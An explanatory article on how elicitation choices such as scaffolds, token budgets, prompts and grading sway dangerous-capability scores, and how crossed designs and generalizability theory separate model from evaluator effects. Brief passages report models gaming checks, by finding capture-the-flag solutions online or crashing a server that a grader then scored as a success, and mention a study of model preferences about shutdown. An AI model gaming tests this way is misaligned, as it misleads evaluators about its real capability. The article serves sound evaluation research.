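# Separating model effects from elicitation effects in dangerous-capability evaluations

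## What does a dangerous-capability score depend on besides the model?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform, or help a person perform, tasks that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or building a biological weapon. The result is usually a score, for example the share of hacking tasks the model solved. The score depends on the model itself and on the instructions, tools, amount of computation and number of tries that the testers give the model.

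*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for dangerous-capability evaluations. It focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and listed nine capabilities to test for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and the ability to build other AI systems. It distinguished these from a model's propensity to do harm, which requires a different kind of test. Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations on their own models, with the deepest access. Independent auditors and governments also run them, as do outside researchers, who usually work through an online interface. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of AI systems since 2023, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests of a new model from Anthropic.

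Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results of dangerous-capability evaluations to inform developers' decisions about whether to delay or pause a training run, whether and with what restrictions to release a model, how heavily to guard it against theft, and what to tell regulators. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomy, published example guidance that bases the recommended safeguards on the score and on how fast scores are rising.

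### From task to score

A capture-the-flag task is a standard exercise for human hackers. The competitor has to exploit a weakness in a deliberately vulnerable server to read a secret string of characters, the flag. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case study in which the institute gave nine models 71 of these tasks.

Each attempt began with one message giving the model its role and another stating the task. The model replied with some commentary and a request to use a tool. Software ran the tool inside an isolated Linux machine and returned the output to the model, and the cycle repeated. The model had five tools: a Python interpreter, a command line, two programs for taking compiled software apart, and one for submitting a flag. If a reply didn't request a tool, the software inserted a message urging the model to continue. The attempt ended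 when the model submitted the right flag, when the exchange became longer than the model could take in, or when the model had used 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Every model attempted every task ten times, for 6,390 attempts in all. The headline score was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in its ten attempts. The newest model from each of the two developers scored 55%.

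AISI's staff chose the ten attempts, five tools and 2.5 million tokens, and another evaluation team could reasonably have chosen differently. These choices are part of elicitation, which is everything evaluators do after training to bring out a model's ability: prompts, tools, scaffold, compute budget, fine-tuning and the choice among attempts. The evaluation team chooses the elicitation, runs the tests and scores them. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and turns its outputs into actions. AISI's study used the cycle just described, a common scaffold design called ReAct. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, evaluators who neglect elicitation may badly underestimate what a skilled malicious user could get out of a model.

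### Seven choices that move a score

A score depends partly on the prompt, and an error there can make a task nearly impossible. AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, the documentation for a set of capture-the-flag tasks from Google DeepMind, records a May 2026 correction to a prompt that had asked for an administrator's "password hash", a scrambled form of the password, when the flag was the password itself. An agent that took the instruction literally was looking for something the database did not contain. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines list similar faults, such as code that accidentally cuts off the end of the task description. A prompt can also raise a score, for instance by encouraging the model to break the task into steps or explaining how its tools work.

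The tools a model is given limit what it can try. With a command line, it can run an attack, see it fail and adjust, rather than only describe one. Isolating the test machine too strictly lowers the score, and giving the model too much access inflates it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test logs for cheating on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. It found four successes that counted towards a hacking score but involved no hacking, because the model had looked up the solution online. Three were by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one was by its predecessor, o3.

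A scaffold that suits one model can hamper another. Three of the nine models in AISI's case study called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, so the scaffold repeatedly prompted them to continue, and these reminders filled their context windows. AISI thought a few changes to the prompts might have helped. Some scaffold features can both help and hurt the same model. METR gives the example of an agent that checks every step carefully, which prevents mistakes but can use up the token budget before the agent finishes the task.

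A score depends on the token budget, which limits how long the model can work on a task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security firm Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A team that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. The effect varies by subject. When McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual, scores rose a good deal on hard mathematics but hardly changed on a set of medical conversations.

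If one success is enough, more attempts raise a score almost automatically. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But with a fixed token budget, more attempts leave fewer tokens for each. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones on the same total budget. The ten short attempts did much better on medical conversations, but three recent models did slightly worse with them on mathematics.

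Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can stop a model from refusing. In about 30% of its attempts, one model in AISI's case study did little except apologise and decline, often by typing the apology into the tool meant for flags. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had declined. METR counts refusals as "spurious" failures because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them, and a malicious insider or someone who stole the model could do that. But fine-tuning on the test's own solutions inflates the score, and fine-tuning too closely on practice tasks can lower performance on the real ones.

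Finally, the score depends on the scoring rule. An all-or-nothing check for the flag is simple and clear, but it gives no credit to an agent that got most of the way, as a speaker in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* points out. Automatic checks can also record false successes. On a task from CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software flaws, CAISI saw GPT-4o flood the server with random data until it stopped responding. The grader counted an unresponsive server as a success, even though the model had never used the flaw. The score also depends on which submissions count. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission in an attempt was right, and solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks when they counted only the first or the last.

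### Confounding

Suppose team 1 tests model A and reports that it solved 40% of a set of tasks, while team 2 tests model B on the same tasks and reports 55%. Model B may be the better hacker. Or team 2 may have drawn more out of its model, with a larger budget, say, or a scaffold that happened to suit it. This is confounding: two causes change together, so the data cannot show how much each contributed. In its simplest form the comparison is a single equation with two unknowns:

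15 points = (advantage of model B over model A) + (advantage of team 2's elicitation over team 1's)

The whole 15-point gap may come from the models, but the equation fits equally well if team 2's elicitation added 20 points and model B is actually 5 points worse. Running more tasks, or repeating each one more often, measures the gap more precisely but doesn't show how much of it comes from the models and how much from elicitation. The teams can help separate the two by testing each other's models, which gives them a second equation.

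Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, describes the same situation with each team using its own best scaffold, and shows that the concern matters in practice. On a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, changing only the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points. Confounding can easily occur even when an experimenter tries to prevent it. Starace meant to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but ReAct had a web browser instead of the web search tool the other two used, and it had no text editor. As Starace acknowledges, any comparison between ReAct and the other two therefore mixes the effects of the scaffold's structure and its tools.

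### Three quantities an evaluator may want

Before separating the causes, an evaluator has to decide what to measure, since "the model's capability" can mean at least three things. It can mean the model's score with one particular scaffold and settings, its average score over the range of elicitation that competent teams might reasonably choose, or its ceiling, the highest score that capable elicitation could reach. Some invented scores show how much these can differ.

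| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 35% | 70% | 45% | 70% |
| Model B | 45% | 50% | 55% | 50% | 55% |

Model B leads by 15 points with scaffold 1 and by 5 points on average, but Model A leads by 15 points when each model uses its best scaffold. All three comparisons are correct, but they are relevant to different decisions.

When a company is about to release a product whose scaffold, tools and limits it controls, it needs the model's score with that one scaffold. A score with one scaffold can also represent one kind of attacker, and AISI tries to match its elicitation to the skills and resources of different malicious actors. The product's limits have to hold in practice, though. METR points out that once a model is widely available, many users will try many approaches, and the evaluator's setup is only one of them.

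An average score across reasonable elicitation methods suits comparisons, such as when a government institute chooses which of several models to examine first or a researcher estimates how fast the field is moving. Neither result should depend on a single scaffold that happens to favour one model. But evaluators must decide which methods are reasonable and how much weight to give each, and different choices can give different averages.

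Decisions that are hard to reverse should be based on the ceiling. Examples are whether to publish a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it up), how strongly to protect them from theft, and whether to declare the model below a danger threshold, a capability level at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. But nobody observes the ceiling directly. The 70% in the table is only the highest of three results, and a fourth scaffold might do better. METR's guidelines target what a plausible amount of further work could reach. Under them, evaluators fix the failures that are easy to fix, then declare that they do not expect another team to do significantly better. Ideally, another team would then try. METR presented the guidelines as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation that way.

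For cyber tasks, at least, the price of computing gives little reason to assume that only attackers with a state's resources could reach the ceiling. AISI reports that an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Most of the expense falls on the evaluator, who has to run many tasks many times, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

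### Successive models and trends

Comparisons over time are confounded in the same way as comparisons between teams, because scaffolds and prompting methods improve along with models. If an evaluator tests a 2024 model with 2024 methods and a 2026 model with 2026 methods, the rise in the score combines both kinds of progress. Uneven effort across models has a similar effect. METR publishes widely cited estimates of time horizons, meaning the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human takes) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Starace notes that METR devoted two to three engineer-weeks to adapting scaffolds to two of the models it tested and put less effort into the others.

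Holding elicitation fixed can make progress look slower than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a human. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones newer models are just becoming able to do. One recent model's time horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Older models gained less. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days at that budget, against 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. The rate of progress an evaluator reports therefore depends in part on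 the budget it chose, even if it used the same budget for every model.

Testing old and new models at several token budgets avoids this problem. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 in this way, on simulated attacks that included a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. Readers can then compare models at the same budget and see how each model's results change with budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend the same practice for any evaluation that tracks trends or informs a safety threshold. It addresses only the token budget, one of the seven choices. Their main experiment used a single scaffold, and they caution that some of the differences they found between benchmarks may come from that scaffold.

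## How does a crossed design separate the model's effect from the evaluator's?

In a crossed design, every team tests every model. A gap between two models' scores from the same team can't come from a difference between teams, and a gap between two teams' scores on the same model can't come from a difference between models. A fairly simple statistical model combines these comparisons to estimate how much the models and the teams each contribute to the differences in scores.

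### The five parts of a score

Let Y be the score when team t tests model m. The statistical model treats it as a sum of five terms:

Y = μ + aₘ + bₜ + cₘₜ + e

score = grand mean + model effect + team effect + interaction + run-to-run error

The grand mean μ is the average score over all models and teams. The model effect aₘ is model m's average score across teams minus μ, and the team effect bₜ is team t's average score across models minus μ. The team effect includes everything that makes a team's scores generally high or low, including its scaffold, token budget, mistakes in running the tests and generosity in scoring them.

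The interaction cₘₜ is the effect specific to one pairing of model and team. If team 2's scaffold suits model B, B scores higher with team 2 than their separate averages would predict. The last term, e, is the difference between one run's score and the average score over many runs by the same team on the same model with the same settings. Language models' output is partly random, so two runs with identical settings rarely solve exactly the same tasks.

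When each model has its own team, the data cannot determine the model and team effects separately. As in the earlier comparison of two teams, adding 20 points to team 2's effect and subtracting 20 from its model's effect fits the scores equally well. In a crossed design, raising team 2's effect by 20 points also raises the predicted scores of the other models that team 2 tested, so those predictions no longer match the data.

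Using one team for every model is better, but it hides the team effect completely. The team adds the same amount to every score, and that amount becomes part of the grand mean. Any interaction between team and model becomes part of the model effects, so the results describe the models as that team tests them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same problem in evaluations where one language model, the judge, grades the answers of other models. With a single judge, the judge's errors merge with the other sources of variation, and no statistic calculated afterwards can separate them.

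*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for telling two sources of variation apart, which is that some scores that share one source must differ in the other. A design in which each model has its own team fails this condition, because any two scores that share a model also share a team. A complete grid easily meets it, and a partly filled grid can too if enough models and teams overlap.

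### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers have long faced the same problem, because a student's essay mark depends on the question and the examiner as well as the student. Classical test theory divides a mark into a true score and a single error term. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to split that error by source, and gave a full account in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Recent work on AI evaluation usually takes its estimation methods from Robert Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

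In this theory, the object of measurement is what an evaluator wants to learn about, and facets are the conditions that vary around it. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the object is usually the model and the teams are a facet, just as in education the object is usually a student and the examiners are a facet. The choice of object depends on the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. Hardy and colleagues count a good fit between a model and a scaffold as signal when the aim is to choose a finished product, but as error when the aim is to rank the underlying models.

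A generalizability study first estimates a variance component for each source, meaning how much of the spread in scores comes from that source. A decision study then uses these components to predict how dependable other designs would be, such as the same evaluation with two teams instead of four.

### A worked example

Suppose four teams each test three models once, on the same tasks. The scores below are invented and give the percentage of tasks solved.

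| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 | 24 | 36 | 36 | 30 |
| Model B | 28 | 40 | 40 | 52 | 40 |
| Model C | 41 | 47 | 53 | 59 | 50 |
| Average | 31 | 37 | 43 | 49 | 40 |

All four teams rank C first, B second and A third, but team 4's scores average 18 points higher than team 1's.

If team 4 had tested only model A and team 1 only model B, a reader would see 36% for A and 28% for B and conclude that A was ahead by 8 points. In the full grid, model A scores 10 points lower than B on average, and team 4 scores 18 points higher than team 1. Both scores fall 3 points below what the averages predict, so interaction and error add nothing to the gap, which is −10 + 18 + 0 = 8. The worse model comes out ahead in four of the 36 ways to give two of the three models to two different teams, but never when the same team tests both.

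To estimate the components, an analyst first calculates a mean square for each source, which measures how widely the averages spread.

The model averages lie −10, 0 and +10 points from the grand mean, and the squares of these distances add up to 200. Each average covers four teams, so the analyst multiplies by 4 to get 800, then divides by 2, one less than the number of models, to get a mean square of 400. The team averages lie −9, −3, +3 and +9 points from the grand mean, and the squares of these distances add up to 180. Multiplying by 3, the number of models, and dividing by 3, one less than the number of teams, gives a mean square of 180.

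The remainder is the part of each score that the model and team averages don't predict. Model A's average is 10 points below the grand mean of 40 and team 1's is 9 below, so the predicted score for that pairing is 40 − 10 − 9 = 21. The actual score was 24, which is 3 points higher. All eight scores for models A and B are 3 points above or below their predictions, and all four for model C match exactly. The squared differences add up to 72. Dividing by 6, which is (3 − 1) × (4 − 1), gives a mean square of 12.

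These mean squares aren't yet variance components. Even if the three models were equally capable, their averages would differ a little because of the remainder, so the analyst has to subtract that contribution:

model component = (400 − 12) / 4 = 97

team component = (180 − 12) / 3 = 56

remainder = 12

| Source | Mean square | Variance component | Share of total | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
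| Models | 400 | 97 | 59% | 9.8 |
| Teams | 180 | 56 | 34% | 7.5 |
| Remainder | 12 | 12 | 7% | 3.5 |

The subtraction can give a negative number when a source contributes little or nothing. A variance can't be negative, so Brennan's procedure sets the estimate to zero. Such a zero means the design couldn't distinguish the source's effect from noise, which is weaker than showing that the source has no effect.

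### Relative and absolute reliability

Relative reliability describes how dependably a design ranks models, and absolute reliability how dependably it fixes the level of each score. Generalizability theory calls them the generalizability coefficient and the index of dependability. Both run from 0 to 1. Write σ²ₘ for the model component, σ²ₜ for the team component, σ²ᵣ for the remainder and k for the number of teams that test every model. Then:

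relative reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ᵣ/k)

absolute reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₜ/k + σ²ᵣ/k)

The team component appears only in the second formula. A generous team raises every model's score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking alone but changes all the levels. With one team, the example gives:

relative reliability = 97 / (97 + 12) = 97/109 = 0.89

absolute reliability = 97 / (97 + 56 + 12) = 97/165 = 0.59

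The first figure means that if two randomly chosen teams tested a large set of models like these, their scores would have a correlation of about 0.89. The second is lower because two teams can agree closely about which models are better and still report quite different percentages.

With four teams, the team component and the remainder shrink to a quarter of their size:

relative reliability = 97 / (97 + 3) = 0.97

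absolute reliability = 97 / (97 + 14 + 3) = 97/114 = 0.85

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of benchmarks that language models grade, uses 0.8 as the conventional standard for adequate reliability. In the example, one team would meet that standard for a ranking, but three would be needed for levels.

If each model has its own team, the team effects no longer cancel. They then count as errors in the ranking too, and its reliability falls from 0.89 to 0.59.

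*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which compares language-model judges with human ones, calculates the one-evaluator figures directly from the mean squares. Its formula for relative reliability is (model mean square − remainder) / (model mean square + (k − 1) × remainder). In the example, that is (400 − 12) / (400 + 3 × 12) = 388/436, or 0.89 again. The formula for absolute reliability adds k × (team mean square − remainder) / (number of models) to the denominator. Here that adds 4 × 168/3 = 224, which gives 388/660, or 0.59.

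Reliability also depends on how different the models are. If the three models had averaged 38, 40 and 42, with the same teams and the same remainder, the model component would be only 1, and one team's relative reliability would fall to 1/13, or 0.08. The teams would be no worse at testing, but they would have much smaller differences to detect. When Anand compared only current frontier models, differences between them accounted for 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four sets of test questions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in a measurement and the prompts around the test items mattered far more. With one prompt, relative reliability was 0.018 and absolute reliability was 0.014.

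Anand prefers to report the smallest difference between two models that a design can detect, because he could estimate it more precisely. Reliability depends on the variance between models, and in his data the uncertainty in that variance exceeded 100% of the estimate, against roughly ±7% for the smallest detectable difference. When the same k teams test both models once, this difference is approximately:

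smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × σ²ᵣ/k)

In the example, this gives 9.6 points when one team tests both models and 4.8 when four teams do. If a different team tests each model, the team component is added to the remainder and the figure rises to 22.9 points. Chance could then easily produce a gap as large as the true 10-point gap between neighbouring models. Even with eight teams, four for each model, the figure is 11.4 points, which is still higher than with one team that tests both.

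### Why repeated runs matter

Each team in the example ran each model once, so the remainder of 12 combines interaction and run-to-run error. Model A scored 3 points higher with team 1 than expected from the averages. Team 1's scaffold may have suited model A, or the run may have been lucky, and we can't tell which from one score.

Adding more facets doesn't solve this. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analysed 14,400 automated essay scores, covering 300 writers, two tasks, six ways of encoding the text and four ways of turning the encoding into a score. This design allowed 15 variance components to be estimated, but there was only one score for each combination, so the interaction of all four sources still included pure error. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) has the same limit in its study of 16 language models rating school lessons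 with different prompts.

The remedy is for each team to run each model several times under the same settings. The differences among those runs come only from run-to-run error, and subtracting that error from the remainder leaves the interaction. The two need different treatment. With r runs by each team, the remainder in the reliability formulas becomes:

σ²ᵣ = interaction + (run-to-run error)/r

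More runs reduce only the error, while more teams reduce both the error and the interaction. If repeated runs show that the remainder of 12 is 9 error and 3 interaction, ten runs by one team would raise relative reliability from 0.89 to 97/(97 + 3 + 0.9), or 0.96. If the remainder is 2 error and 10 interaction, ten runs would raise it only to 0.90, and even unlimited runs would barely improve on that.

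An analyst could easily mistake noise for interaction. As a rough estimate, if the test has 200 tasks and a model has a 40% chance of solving each, noise alone gives its percentage score a variance of 40 × 60 / 200 = 12, which would account for the whole remainder. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers the variance, but the evaluator needs repeated runs to measure by how much.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) compares repeating measurements with adding prompt formats. Hung asked language models about their preferences using five prompt formats, which he calls instruments, and repeated every measurement five times. The reliability of a model's pattern of preferences was 0.348. He projects that doubling the repetitions would raise it to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516.

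Anand used three repetitions, but the service that passed his requests to the judges stored earlier answers. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgements were exact copies, so run-to-run error appeared to be zero. An evaluation team has to check that each run produces a new answer.

The team also has to decide what a repeat includes. Running the same scaffold again captures the randomness in the model's output, but not how much the result would change if the team designed its elicitation afresh or a different colleague scored the transcripts. Hardy and colleagues recommend repeating the grading as well as the run, where possible, so that grading errors aren't mistaken for instability in the model.

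### What four teams reveal about other teams

The estimated standard deviation between teams in the example is 7.5 points, but it comes from only four teams, and an approximate 95% interval runs from about 4 to 29 points. This interval assumes that team effects follow a normal distribution and, for simplicity, that the remainder is exactly 12. Under these assumptions, the team sum of squares (540) divided by the true value of the team mean square follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and 95% of that distribution lies between 0.216 and 9.35. The interval for the true mean square is therefore 540/9.35 to 540/0.216, or about 58 to 2,500. Subtracting 12, dividing by 3 and taking the square root of each limit gives the interval for the standard deviation.

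If the standard deviation between teams is 4 points, teams differ little more than repeated runs might, but if it is 29, the choice of team could matter more than the choice of model. One team's absolute reliability, estimated above at 0.59, would be 0.78 at the lower end of the interval and 0.10 at the upper end, even with the other components held at their estimates. Ten teams with the same mean squares would narrow the interval to about 5 to 14 points, and twenty to about 5.5 to 11. Three models give equally weak evidence about models in general, since by the same method the standard deviation between models could be anywhere from 5 to 63 points.

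*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows the same problem in real data. It used five models with complete results to estimate how reliably an overall safety score would rank models across scaffolds and benchmarks. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the score's reliability could be almost anywhere from useless to very good. The study concluded that its data did not support basing deployment decisions on a single combined safety score.

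The example does provide good evidence about its own four teams. The 18-point gap between teams 4 and 1 has a standard error of about 2.8 points, because three models contribute to it. The practical difference between treating teams as fixed and treating them as random is whether the conclusions are limited to these four teams or extend to others.

With fixed teams, the conclusions apply only to the teams that took part. That is appropriate if, say, a regulator always uses the same four contractors and wants to correct for their differences. Model B's average of 40% then describes how B performs when those four contractors test it, and the choice of teams adds no uncertainty.

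Treating teams as random means treating the four as a sample from a wider population, in order to predict what another competent team would find. The standard error of B's average is then √((56 + 12)/4), or about 4.1 points, and with one team it would be 8.2. Most questions about danger call for this treatment, because the people who might misuse a model are not among the contractors hired to evaluate it. Some questions instead concern the highest score across teams, which a statistical model of averages does not directly estimate.

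Treating teams as a random effect requires the evaluator to specify which population they represent. Evaluators usually recruit whoever is qualified and available, which is not a random sample. Hung acknowledges that he treated a convenience selection of models as random in the same way. The choice of population can change the conclusion. Anand calculated the highest reliability one judge could reach with unlimited questions on MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. It was 0.600 when the population of judges included an outdated judge and a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 when it included only current models. An evaluation that mixes specialist security firms with newcomers will likewise give a larger team component than one restricted to specialists, though each estimate can be right for its own population.

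Teams may also not be fully independent. If two of the four teams use the same scaffold, the evaluation has sampled fewer than four approaches to elicitation. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* measured how much ignoring this kind of overlap inflates a reliability estimate. Its 36 prompts combined six options of one kind with six of another. Treating the prompts as unrelated gave a reliability of 0.629, while accounting for their shared options gave 0.257.

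The team effect still combines the effects of scaffold, budget and grading. A grid of models and teams can show that team 4 gets higher scores, but not which of these is responsible. To find out, the evaluator has to vary them separately, for instance by having each team use two scaffolds on every model. The effect of anything held constant throughout the evaluation becomes part of the grand mean or the model effects, as the team's effect does when there is only one team.

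### Pass/fail results

The worked example used percentages, but the underlying data are usually passes and failures on individual tasks. Analysing them with the additive model above causes two problems.

Percentage scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, which limits how much a scaffold can change them. A better scaffold might raise a model from 50% to 73%, but it can't add 23 points to a model that already solves 90% of the tasks, and it probably wouldn't add 23 points to a model that solves 5%. In an additive statistical model, these unequal gains would appear as interactions between scaffolds and models, even if the scaffold helped every model in the same underlying way. This distortion is severe near zero, where scores on dangerous-capability tests often fall.

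The other problem is that a single pass or failure is very noisy. Even an analyst who knew that a model had exactly a 40% chance of solving a task couldn't predict whether a given attempt would succeed. Hardy and colleagues point out that an additive analysis puts all of this unavoidable noise into the remainder, and so understates the share of variance due to models, scaffolds and other named sources. When they pooled results from nine benchmarks, the remainder was 46% of the variance in an additive analysis and 24% in a logistic one.

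A logistic mixed model deals with both. It predicts the probability of success on each task through the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds of success = overall level + task + model + team + (task × model) + (task × team) + (model × team)

On this scale, how much an effect changes a percentage depends on the starting percentage. A team effect of +1 raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 5% chance only to about 12.5%. "Mixed" means the analyst can treat some terms as random draws from a population and others as fixed. The task terms matter because tasks differ in difficulty and a team's tools may help with some tasks and not others. The analyst again needs repeated runs to separate the three-way interaction of task, model and team from random variation.

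The logistic model can also be fitted when some scores are missing. The mean-square method in the worked example needs a score for every pairing, and real evaluations often lack some. Hung planned to compare eight models, but 158 of his 3,000 cells had no usable score. The missing scores came from three models, one of which kept running out of tokens, and he had to drop all three from the main analysis. Using a mixed model doesn't remove the bias that arises when scores are missing for a reason related to the result, as when an AI model refuses only the most dangerous tasks.

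Government evaluators have begun to recommend these methods. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows how mixed models can estimate the difficulty of each task and the sources of variance. CAISI reports that the approach often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques in tests on 22 frontier models and three general benchmarks.

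A better statistical model cannot make up for a small number of teams or scaffolds. With results from 13 scaffolds, Hardy and colleagues estimated the standard deviation between scaffolds at 0.79 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.74. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average would hardly change a 50% chance of success at the lower end of that interval, but would raise it to 85% at the upper end.

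Log-odds are also awkward when a threshold is set as a percentage. A threshold might require extra safeguards when a model solves 40% of the tasks, but reliability on the log-odds scale doesn't directly describe how dependable that percentage is. The analyst has to convert the statistical model's predictions, with their uncertainty, back into percentages before comparing them with the threshold. Hardy and colleagues therefore calculate absolute reliability on the original scale, although this means accepting the weaknesses of the additive model.

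### Testing the analysis on data with no evaluator effect

The estimated team component can be positive even when teams have no effect. In a grid of three models and four teams with no team effect, the team mean square would exceed the remainder mean square by chance about 45% of the time, giving a positive estimate. If the analyst sets negative estimates to zero, the average estimate would be too high, because no negative estimates would remain to offset the positive ones.

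For a small, complete grid, a textbook test is enough to check whether an apparent team effect could be due to chance. In the worked example, the team mean square is 15 times the remainder mean square, and a ratio that large would arise in only about 3 of every 1,000 studies without a team effect. More complicated analyses need a simulation. The evaluator generates artificial data of the same size as the real data, with differences between models but none between teams, and runs the entire analysis on them. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how large the estimated team effect can be when the true effect is zero.

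Hung's study of AI preferences shows why this is necessary. He asked models about 15 outcomes, including being shut down and losing memory between conversations, using five prompt formats. One asked for a choice between two outcomes, two looked for the point at which a model would stop accepting a downside, one asked for an exchange rate, and one asked the model to predict its own choice. His main figure, the share of the differences between models' preferences that changed with the format, was 0.876. He calculated it from a component of 0.196 that varied with format and a component of 0.028 that persisted across formats.

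Hung generated 200 artificial studies to find out what that number would be if format had no effect. In each study, every model had one set of preferences, which all five formats measured. The right answer was therefore zero, but the analysis gave an average of 0.278, with 5% of the studies above 0.365 and a maximum of 0.442. The formats collect different amounts of data and so differ in precision, and part of that difference shows up in the analysis as disagreement between formats.

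The measured value of 0.876 was far above all 200 artificial results, so the finding passed the check. A value of 0.35 would have failed, although it would have looked like a substantial effect without the check. Hung had committed in advance to reporting any result within the artificial range as null, and to claiming only the part of a higher result that lay above the range. The range applies only to studies with the same numbers of models, formats, outcomes and repetitions as Hung's, so each new design needs its own simulation.

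Simulated data can only contain the kinds of noise the analyst thought to include. Anand added a check with real data. For twelve of the systems he was comparing, he collected two more sets of answers under identical settings, which gave him pairs with a true difference of zero. An evaluation with several teams could do something similar by giving a team the same model twice under different names. If the two scores differed by more than repeated runs normally do, the testing or the analysis would be producing differences that did not come from the model.

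## How far do scores move when only the elicitation changes?

Experiments that hold the model and the tasks fixed have found elicitation effects ranging from almost nothing to nearly 50 percentage points. The size of the effect depends on the tasks, which part of the elicitation changes, and how good the elicitation was to begin with. Most of these experiments use general benchmarks, and only the ones on cyber tasks test a dangerous capability directly.

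### METR's early estimates

In 2024, METR tried to measure how much a modest amount of extra work on elicitation could raise a model's score. It assembled 195 tasks, including repairing servers, copying a simple game, answering science questions and estimating quantities. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task.

With a basic scaffold that offered only a command line and Python, the raw version of OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training to follow instructions, solved 30%. METR then kept that version and raised its score to 38% by improving the scaffold. The new scaffold used OpenAI's own format for calling tools and added tools for editing files, browsing and viewing images. At each step, the agent also proposed eight actions and took the one that a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, scored highest.

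That 8-point rise was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the true rise could have been anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, it is hard to improve its performance dramatically further. It was easier to make performance worse. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

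METR said its estimates might be too high because it had picked tasks of middling difficulty, which can exaggerate differences between agents, and had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It said they might be too low because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service. It also suspected that dangerous tasks might leave more room for improvement than ordinary ones, because OpenAI had probably done less to train its models for them.

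### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Later work has found larger scaffold effects. Starace used 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on web search, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace planned for five models to attempt every question three times with each of three scaffolds, for 6,255 attempts in all, and publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

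In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the second, planner-actor-rater, the same model plays three roles. The planner writes a plan, the actor carries it out, and the rater checks the answer and can ask for more work. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then follows it in a fresh conversation.

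The table gives the Level 2 results, leaving out attempts that crashed because of a fault described below. The last two columns are calculated from unrounded values.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Widest gap | Gap between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 3 |
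| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 4 |

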